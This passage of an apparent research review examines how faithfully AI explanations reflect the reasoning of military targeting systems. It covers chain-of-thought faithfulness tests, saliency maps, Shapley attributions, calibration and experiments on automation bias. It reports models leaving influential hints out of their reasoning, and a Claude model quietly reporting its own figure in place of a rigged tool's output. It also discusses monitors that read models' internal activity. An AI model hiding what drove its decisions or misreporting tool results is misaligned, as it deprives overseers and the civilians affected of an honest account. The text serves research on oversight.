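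| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Traces were most likely to leave out hints that resemble ordinary pressure to agree. Such pressure is common in a military headquarters, where it can come from a senior officer's opinion or a note that an earlier review approved the target.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers shown to users. A keyword search, which gives only approximate figures, found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Li and colleagues distinguish between the raw trace, a summary released in its place, and the explanation shown to the user. They warn that each step can lose information or add distortions. A summary might omit a passage expressing uncertainty. Good test results for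 the raw trace don't apply to a targeting display that shows only the final explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) criticize the cue test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They worked mainly with small models and had them write many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 attempts. With hints hidden in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. The distinction between incomplete and false traces is much more useful to researchers who want to know why something is missing than to a commander, who normally sees one trace and would still not learn about the old database entry.

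A more practical problem is that the test can only score cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less often with better models, which leaves fewer cases to score. They quote Anthropic's statement in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness.

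### Removing and altering steps

Researchers also test faithfulness by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the model's answer changes. At Anthropic, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four versions of this test, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

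In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

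The model's answer often did not depend on its written reasoning. Cutting the trace short changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace does not come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, which suggests that its choice of words did not contain hidden information useful to the model.

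These tests show whether the answer depends on the trace, but not whether the trace is complete. A model could follow every written step and still have chosen its starting point because of a hint it never mentioned. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment.

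In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to targeting work. They asked 12 models to fill in a structured form, such as a marking scheme or a list of yes-or-no questions, and then to reach a decision that followed from the form by a fixed rule. They then changed entries in the form and asked for the decision again. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions matched their own answers to the listed questions 72% of the time on average. The decisions matched the form both before and after the change only 49% of the time.

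Models were also generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. A targeting checklist needs the opposite, because an analyst who corrects "no sign of civilian use" from true to false needs the recommendation to change with it. Somov and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when the model passed the completed form to an external program that worked out the result. An armed force could do the same with fixed rules, such as blocking any nomination whose location nobody has confirmed within a set period. This would not work for proportionality, which requires judgement.

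### Whether larger models are more faithful

Lanham and colleagues found that, on most of the tasks they studied, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. If this held generally, buying a more capable model would mean getting less trustworthy explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned that interpretation. A larger model may be able to answer correctly without the written steps, so measuring its dependence on them may partly measure ability rather than faithfulness.

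Xin's box puzzle avoids this difficulty because no model in the study could solve the longer versions without writing out the steps. Xin replaced one arrangement the model had written with a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it. In one family of models, the smallest continued from the wrong arrangement 16 to 18% of the time, and the largest 97 to 100%. Larger models therefore relied more on their written steps when the task required them.

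Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and its score on the cue test, which checks whether it mentions hints. Hase and Potts (*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026) also found that, without special training, larger models were not more faithful. The type of task seems to matter more than the model's size. A buyer can't infer from a model's general ability that its account of a particular nomination will be complete.

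### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne and colleagues tested faithfulness without planted hints, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer when one or two details changed, first without its explanation and then with it.

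The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, predictions were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and about 82% with them. The explanations therefore removed about 35% of the error (roughly 9.5 of 27.5 percentage points). Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose steadily with model size in one family of open models but had no clear trend among the commercial ones.

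The study by Mayne and colleagues is the best evidence that models' explanations contain real information about their behaviour. It is less clear how much of that information comes from a model's knowledge of itself, because predictions of its behaviour improved almost as much when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the improvement was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other models.

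In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas, the only questions about whom to kill, produced the weakest results of the seven subjects, with an average improvement of 6%, against 43% for diabetes.

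The main results concern explanations that the models wrote for users. In a comparison limited to one family of models, these explanations were more useful for prediction than the raw traces, which were more than five times as long. This is compatible with Young's finding that final answers leave out the hints, because Mayne and colleagues explicitly asked for an explanation of the decision, and a short list of deciding factors is easier to use than several pages of working.

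Their readers were all language models, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses human participants, which is closer to a supervisor's situation. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether to deploy something or halt, which is closer to a supervisor's decision. The models' stated reasons left out some factors that changed the decision and emphasised others that had little influence. This may be partly because changes to numbers are easier to name than changes to wording; a targeting file contains both numbers and wording.

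### Checking the tests themselves

All these tests estimate something nobody can observe directly, so to find out how well they work, researchers need a model whose real reasons they know. Zaman and Srivastava created such cases in another 2025 paper, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. Suppose researchers give one copy of a model the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another copy the false fact that London is. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "no, because Berlin is" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

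A good test should score a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, which guessing would do half the time. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven common tests, including Lanham and colleagues' four and a version of the prediction test. All seven often did no better than guessing. The main experiments used two fairly small models, false facts supplied through the prompt, and explanations written for the experiments, so the tests might do better in other settings. Still, this is a poor result for tests that people might use to declare a system transparent.

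Newer measures can also give wrong results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several on two models, one already known to mention hints more often. Every measure distinguished the two, but one ranked the less faithful model higher. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that training a model to score better on one measure may not improve its score on others. A claim that a system's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little without the test, the task and the kind of explanation tested.

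### Why traces can still be useful

A trace can leave things out and still reveal a great deal. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes the strongest case for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suspected that the hints usually used to test faithfulness were too simple, because a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. METR therefore gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues that took some work to use. One clue was a note about a software change, in which the answer appeared only as the length of a sentence plus 4,002.

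METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. The model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. METR also built an automatic detector that was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model used a clue, and it worked almost as well on very simple clues, even though models often did not mention those in their traces.

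METR counted a trace as faithful if it showed every major step *or* mentioned the clue. Under the stricter rule that it must mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. The detector raised a false alarm in 3.8% of runs without a clue. If 10 runs in 1,000 involved the behaviour of interest, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 38 of the other runs.

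Even so, METR's result fits well with Xin's puzzle and with Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems. When a model can't do a task without writing, the important steps usually appear in the text, but the model may not rely on the text if it can do the task without it. Training can also make traces less informative. For example, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites other recent work reporting this effect when training rewards only correct answers.

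Training can also help. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning traces that let a second model tell whether a hint had changed the answer. The score for detecting the influence of hints rose by about 35 points, but the improvement did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. In targeting, such hints would include a report that a suspected depot now treats patients.

### What carries over to targeting

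Most of these experiments used exam questions, puzzles or short descriptions with a few fixed answers, and none used target nominations or intelligence files. A nomination may draw on images, intercepted messages and old records, all of them incomplete, and an enemy may have planted some of them. Often nobody knows the right answer before the strike, and it may remain unknown afterwards.

The results probably carry over best to the parts of the work that need many dependent steps. If a language model compares aircraft by distance, fuel, munitions and time on target, the trace is likely to contain much of the real calculation, and staff can check the figures. Identifying a building as a depot may need no written steps at all. A model could take the label straight from the database and then write three paragraphs citing trucks as evidence. The trace is therefore likely to be least dependable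 about what the target is, which is the most important question for distinction.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that faithfulness varies between languages as well as between models. The results of faithfulness tests in English may therefore not hold when a model works through intercepted messages in Arabic or Russian.

Developers may rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 research papers that involved chains of thought. Of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 treated the trace as a way to see how the model works and based important claims on it. Barez and colleagues would keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but they want separate checks before anyone treats them as explanations.

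An armed force could run such a check on its own closed files. It could take 200 old nominations, add a false note to each saying that an earlier review had confirmed the target, and count how many recommendations change and how many of the explanations shown on the screen mention the note. It could also test the influence of real evidence by removing one piece and rerunning the nomination. If the depot's score falls sharply without the database entry, a supervisor has good reason to distrust an explanation that cites trucks instead.

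## Explaining image recognition, scores and combined data

Most of the depot nomination came from software that doesn't write sentences. An image-recognition model put boxes around four vehicles, a second program linked two messages to the building, and a scoring model combined everything into a score of 92%. A language model can describe these results afterwards, but its description doesn't explain how the other programs reached them. To explain that, engineers have to work with the pixels, numbers and records themselves.

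Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, distinguish *local* explanations, which concern a single output, from *global* ones, which describe how a model works overall. A supervisor deciding about one building mainly needs local explanations. Engineers have four main ways to provide them:

| Approach | What it takes in | What it computes | What it returns |
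|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | An image, the model and a label | How strongly each part of the image affects the score for that label | The image with the influential areas coloured |
| Feature attribution | The inputs for one case, the model and a baseline | How much each input moved the score away from the baseline | A list of inputs with an amount beside each |
| Counterfactual explanation | One case, the model and a different result | The smallest change to the case that would give that result | The changed case |
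| Interpretable model | The inputs for one case | The result itself, by steps a person can follow | The result and the steps |

### Heat maps over images

The simplest heat map uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate it with a model that has only two inputs:

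f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient here is the pair of weights, w₁ and w₂. If they are 3 and 1, a small change in the first input changes the output three times as much as the same change in the second. In a neural network, the gradient differs from image to image, and software computes it by working backwards from the label to the pixels. Other methods cover one patch of the image at a time, rerun the model and record how much the score falls.

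If the map for one of the delivery vans is brightest on the shadow beside it, an engineer has good reason to suspect that the model recognises trucks partly by their shadows. A map that is brightest on the van itself is less informative. The van's height, colour and outline all occupy the same pixels, so the map does not show which of them the model responded to.

A map can also look right without depending on anything the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise a truck, so its map ought to change. Second, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a truck might be labelled "dog".

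*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives crisp outlines. An ordinary edge-detecting filter produces similar outlines without recognising anything. A supervisor might find a neatly outlined van convincing even though an untrained network would have produced nearly the same picture.

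Some heat maps pass these tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. For one of them, integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels by influence lost almost all resemblance to the original once the last layer was randomized. More recent methods have also passed, including the one in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024).

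Other researchers have criticised the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both give maps that outline it. The researchers therefore made pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight the object its network was trained to name. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The original test, however, would pass a map of pure noise because the noise would look different every time. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also raises this weakness.

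Passing the random-weights test is therefore only weak evidence that a method works, and failing it is a warning rather than proof that the method is useless. Normally nobody knows what the correct map for an image would be, but with the two-object pictures the researchers decided in advance which object mattered. An armed force could do the same with its own detector, for example by training a copy on images in which only trucks have shadows and checking whether the maps highlight the shadows. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both original tests to models that draw boxes around objects as well as label them, as a targeting system must.

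### Dividing a score among its inputs

A scoring model combines separate inputs, and feature attribution divides the score among them. The best-known method uses the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For input i, out of n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

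S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only those inputs. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when it joins the group. The first bracket weights that amount by the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if the inputs arrive in random order. The sum runs over every such group.

Take a vehicle detector with two inputs, heat and shape. Without either, it gives a baseline score of 0.2. Heat alone gives 0.5, shape alone gives 0.6, and both together give 0.8. There are two possible orders:

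| Order | Heat adds | Shape adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then shape | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Shape, then heat | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Heat contributes 0.25 and shape 0.35, which add up to the full rise of 0.6 above the baseline. Shapley values always add up in this way, which makes them easy to display.

Shapley values can also give credit to inputs that seem irrelevant when removed one at a time. Suppose the same informant's report reaches the system twice, under two file numbers. The score is 0.2 without the report and 0.8 with either copy or both. Removing one copy changes nothing, so a supervisor who reran the nomination without each file in turn would conclude that neither mattered. The Shapley calculation gives each copy 0.3. But the list would look like two sources in agreement, and the supervisor would need the files' provenance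 to tell that they are the same report.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills in a baseline value, such as the average engine temperature in the training data. An engine that looks hot against a winter average may look ordinary against a summer one, which would shrink the contribution of its temperature. A display should therefore show the baseline next to the contributions.

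Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. The number of groups doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give more than a million groups, and an image has far more than 20 pixels. In practice, software samples some of the groups or treats whole regions of an image as single inputs. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) describes one such method. In a test on a simple network with artificial images, the method's maps broke down completely when the network's weights were random, as they should, but so did the maps of every other method compared.

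### Changes that would alter the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes the smallest change to a case that would have led the model to a different result. Software searches for a changed case as close as possible to the original but on the other side of some threshold. Ziadeh and Knoche use the term more loosely, for any evidence against a recommendation.

Suppose the targeting system nominates buildings that score at least 70%. In the earlier reruns, the depot stayed above that level without the satellite image but fell far below it without the database entry. The counterfactual explanation is that the system would not have nominated the depot without the database entry. This one line is easier to read than a list of contributions, and it shows which record most needs checking.

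The search results depend on which changes the designers allow. If they let the search alter the date when someone last confirmed the entry, and no date changes the score, they learn that the model ignores the age of its evidence. They would miss this problem if they left the date out. Image searches need even tighter limits, because the smallest change that switches the label from "truck" to "van" may be scattered pixel changes that no person would notice. A supervisor learns much more from a realistic change, such as removing one vehicle from the scene.

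### Models built to be interpretable

All three methods explain a model from outside. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against relying on them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If an explanation matched the model perfectly, Rudin reasoned, nobody would need the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

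Rudin also objects that an accurate explanation can leave out too much. The article illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and two nearly identical heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used but give no reason to prefer one label to the other.

An interpretable model's steps are visible from the start. The model might be a short list of if-then rules or a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each fact. A scorecard for the depot might give 40 points for a military database entry and subtract 5 for each year since anyone confirmed it. After nine years the entry would contribute minus 5 points, and an analyst could see the rule and dispute it. The designers would also have to decide how much weight to give an old record, which nobody has to do when a network learns its own weights.

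Rudin rejects the usual objection that such models are less accurate, calling this trade-off a myth for many problems, especially those with structured data and meaningful variables. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In Rudin's best-known example, a few rules using age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used by American courts.

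This evidence doesn't carry over easily to raw images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself and the model has to learn what to look for. Some designs try to keep a network's power while making its output traceable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier whose decisions users can trace to individual patches, and its maps do change when the weights are random. But each patch still passes through learned layers, so users can see which patches counted but not necessarily why.

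Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for targeting models that score people and places from records. Data on a person's travel, contacts and phone use is the kind of structured data on which simple models often do well. Before buying an opaque model, an armed force could reasonably require evidence of how much it outperforms the best simple model on the same data. The simple model could still be unjust or mistaken. For example, a rule that adds points for sharing a phone with a suspect is easy to understand, but it would also raise the score of an innocent sister who shares the suspect's phone.

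Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that operators have much need for explanations. Wood argues that explanations mainly help designers and people who investigate faults, while a soldier needs to predict when a system will work. On this basis, soldiers have long used missiles that home in on radar signals. But a good general understanding of a targeting system would not reveal that this particular nomination depends on a nine-year-old record. Predictability seems a better substitute for explanation in a weapon with a few fixed criteria than in software that combines different evidence for every target.

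### What a confidence score means

A confidence score shows, at best, how often outputs of this kind turn out to be right. It doesn't explain why the system produced a particular output. Two buildings can both score 92%, one because of a recent photograph of ammunition crates and the other because of an old database entry.

A score shows how likely a detection is to be correct only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. When a calibrated model scores detections at 90%, nine in ten of them are correct. If only seven in ten are correct, the model is overconfident. Engineers often summarise the mismatch by grouping outputs with similar scores into bands and averaging the gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. Suppose 600 detections score 90% but only 80% of them are correct, while 400 detections score 60% and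 60% are correct. The average gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

An average can hide large errors. If a detector gives every vehicle a score of 90% and is right 98% of the time in desert and 82% in snow, it will look perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of each. A commander fighting in snow would rely on a score that was too high for every target.

Confidence scores can become poorly calibrated in unfamiliar terrain. Objects may look different, as when snow covers a tank's outline. The early Maven software correctly identified far fewer tanks in snow, though the test figures do not show whether its confidence scores fell as well. Objects may also be of a kind absent from the model's training data. Many classifiers divide 100% among a fixed set of labels, so a classifier with only the labels "tank", "truck" and "launcher" must split its score for a combine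 harvester among those three, and may give one of them a high score.

Finally, the target may be rarer than it was in training. Suppose a detector flags 90% of real launchers and 1% of other large vehicles. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, about 91% of its alarms are correct. In a farming district where one in a thousand is a launcher, only about 8% are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but a screen that still showed 91% in the farming district would be badly wrong.

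In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) makes a related distinction between a system that can do a task and one that does it reliably across conditions. Engineers can restore calibration by testing the model on local images with known answers and adjusting its scores. Early in a campaign there may be few such images, and strikes don't reliably supply more, because it may be impossible to establish afterwards what was there.

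### Turning a network's internal activity into text

Newer tools try to read a model's internal activity directly. Between the layers of a language model, information takes the form of long lists of numbers called *activations*. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic for translating these into English. It uses two further language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers, h′, are close to the originals, h. The usual measure is:

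1 − (average squared distance between h and h′) ÷ (variance of h)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one of their experiments, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method supported this. A model preparing a strike plan might similarly substitute its own estimate of civilian casualties for the one from an approved program. The supervisor would then see a figure that appeared to come from the program but didn't.

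The descriptions can also be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these tools that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model was reading. For a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained three different names, all invented. Yet the descriptions did contain real information. A second model that read only the description could pick the original text's continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

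Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at neighbouring points in the text. This is some help to a researcher looking for leads, but targeting usually depends on details such as names, places and dates.

The training method partly explains the errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. Directions to "the old fire station" will get a visitor to the right building if everyone in town calls it that, even if it was always a school. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also stresses that the training objective does not require the text to be faithful, and evaluates each claim separately.

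Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims with a short final phase of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. They also tested whether the descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with different input. If so, rerunning a nomination without the database entry is still a better way to check whether the entry decided the result.

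These tools have nonetheless moved quickly into use. In May, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported that they helped an automated investigator find a motive deliberately planted in a model in 12 to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% without them. Anthropic considered that they took too much computation to run on every word of a long text, because each activation takes hundreds of words or word fragments to describe. By December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

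According to the same update, Anthropic wants them anyway because its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic's team has also turned from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Military buyers should not expect a full explanation of a large network's answers any time soon.

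### Errors across the whole chain

Even a perfect reading of the language model would cover only the last part of the depot nomination. Suppose the model writes that it relied on four military trucks, and the trucks really did determine its answer. It took them from a list produced by the image-recognition model, which had mislabeled two delivery vans as military trucks. Nothing inside the language model could reveal that mistake, because it happened before the language model received any input.

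Each component therefore needs an explanation suited to what it does. For the detector, that might be the original image with a heat map that has passed a test. For the program that linked the messages, it is the list of matching details. For the score, it is each record's contribution and age. A supervisor must also be able to trace a claim in the final text back through these steps to the original evidence, which is impossible if one program passes on a label without the image behind it.

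Small error rates add up over several steps. If a nomination passes through four independent steps and each is right 95% of the time, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so roughly one nomination in five contains at least one error. With ten such steps, about 40% do. These figures are not the share of strikes that would go wrong, because not every error changes the final result and a later step sometimes catches an earlier mistake.

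The steps in a real system are seldom independent. With four steps that are each right 95% of the time, the share of nominations without any error could range from 80%, if the errors never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. When errors coincide, fewer nominations are bad, but the errors are harder to spot. The old depot entry caused errors of this kind, because the software had in effect counted it twice. An armed force can measure the combined error rate only by testing the complete system on cases with known answers, because testing the components separately doesn't show how often their errors coincide.

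## What explanations do to supervisors' decisions

Suppose the commander's screen now shows that nobody has confirmed the depot in nine years, that two of the trucks are delivery vans and that people are queuing outside. The commander might spot the mistake, but might also approve the nomination sooner because a full, well-organised file makes it look thorough. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to show people the displays and record what they decide.

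### Measuring reliance

*Over-reliance* is the share of a system's wrong recommendations that people accept, and *under-reliance* is the share of its right recommendations that they reject. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, raises over-reliance. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject that output more than its accuracy warrants, raises under-reliance. The same person can approve a bad nomination and refuse a good one on the same day.

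Take 100 invented nominations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A commander reviews them without explanations, then reviews an equally difficult set with explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted, out of 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Wrong nominations accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Under-reliance | 11% | 2% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 90 |

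With explanations, the commander made six more correct decisions, for a total of 90, but approving everything without reading it would also have got 90 right. The explanations led to ten more approvals, eight of them right and two wrong. Approving ten of the original 14 rejections at random would have added about seven right approvals and three wrong ones. The explanations therefore made the commander much more willing to approve strikes but hardly any better at judging which to approve. The change is worthwhile only if wrongly approving a strike is less than four times as bad as wrongly refusing one, which few people would accept when the building may be a clinic.

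An experiment can show whether explanations lead supervisors to accept wrong recommendations only if it includes wrong recommendations and counts them separately. Even then, it usually covers only *errors of commission*, in which someone acts on a wrong output. *Errors of omission*, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, are harder to test. For example, a supervisor might overlook a queue of people because the software put no box around it.

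### How readily military personnel accept AI advice

Legal and ethical writers often assume that people will defer to a targeting system so much that their approval becomes little more than a formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that these writers seldom offer evidence for the assumption and overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

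The largest military experiment supports the objection. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

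These results are hard to reconcile with the reports that Israeli staff approved Lavender's suggestions after a very brief look. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says those reports are probably wrong on this point. People may also behave differently in an experiment, where refusing a strike has no consequences and there is no list of further targets to get through.

Kahn and colleagues ran their own experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They showed the cadets pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The correct answer depended on the shape of the wings and tail. After answering, the cadets usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They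 compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

In the easier rounds, where the picture had enough detail to settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

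The result for algorithm aversion is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues counted a trial as aversion when the AI's advice was right and the participant did not switch answers, and they found it in about 45% of trials in both groups. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the software. A bigger problem is that the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice, and the analysis used 516 trials. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as averse to the AI.

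The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped. But the cadets also scored higher in practice (77% correct, against 52% for the public) and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but can't remove every difference between West Point cadets and young people in nine countries.

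The cadets also switched answers more often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they were told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the laboratory, but it couldn't help the cadets because advice from the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A reassuring statement on a targeting screen could likewise make supervisors more willing to follow a system that nobody has tested under local conditions.

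In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone, appeared near friendly soldiers. Trainees were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an image-recognition model produces, which were either right or wrong, and others had none.

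Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often the trainees chose correctly. The trainees had room to improve, because in one series of clips they made many more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and that a warning beforehand that labels could be wrong may have led some to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. A commander looking at the depot can rely less on sight than these trainees could, because nobody can see from above what the building is for.

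Together, these experiments count against the idea that military personnel approve whatever a computer recommends. But none of them tested people who had used a system for months and seen it succeed almost every time, when complacency seems most likely. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

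### Whether explanations improve judgement

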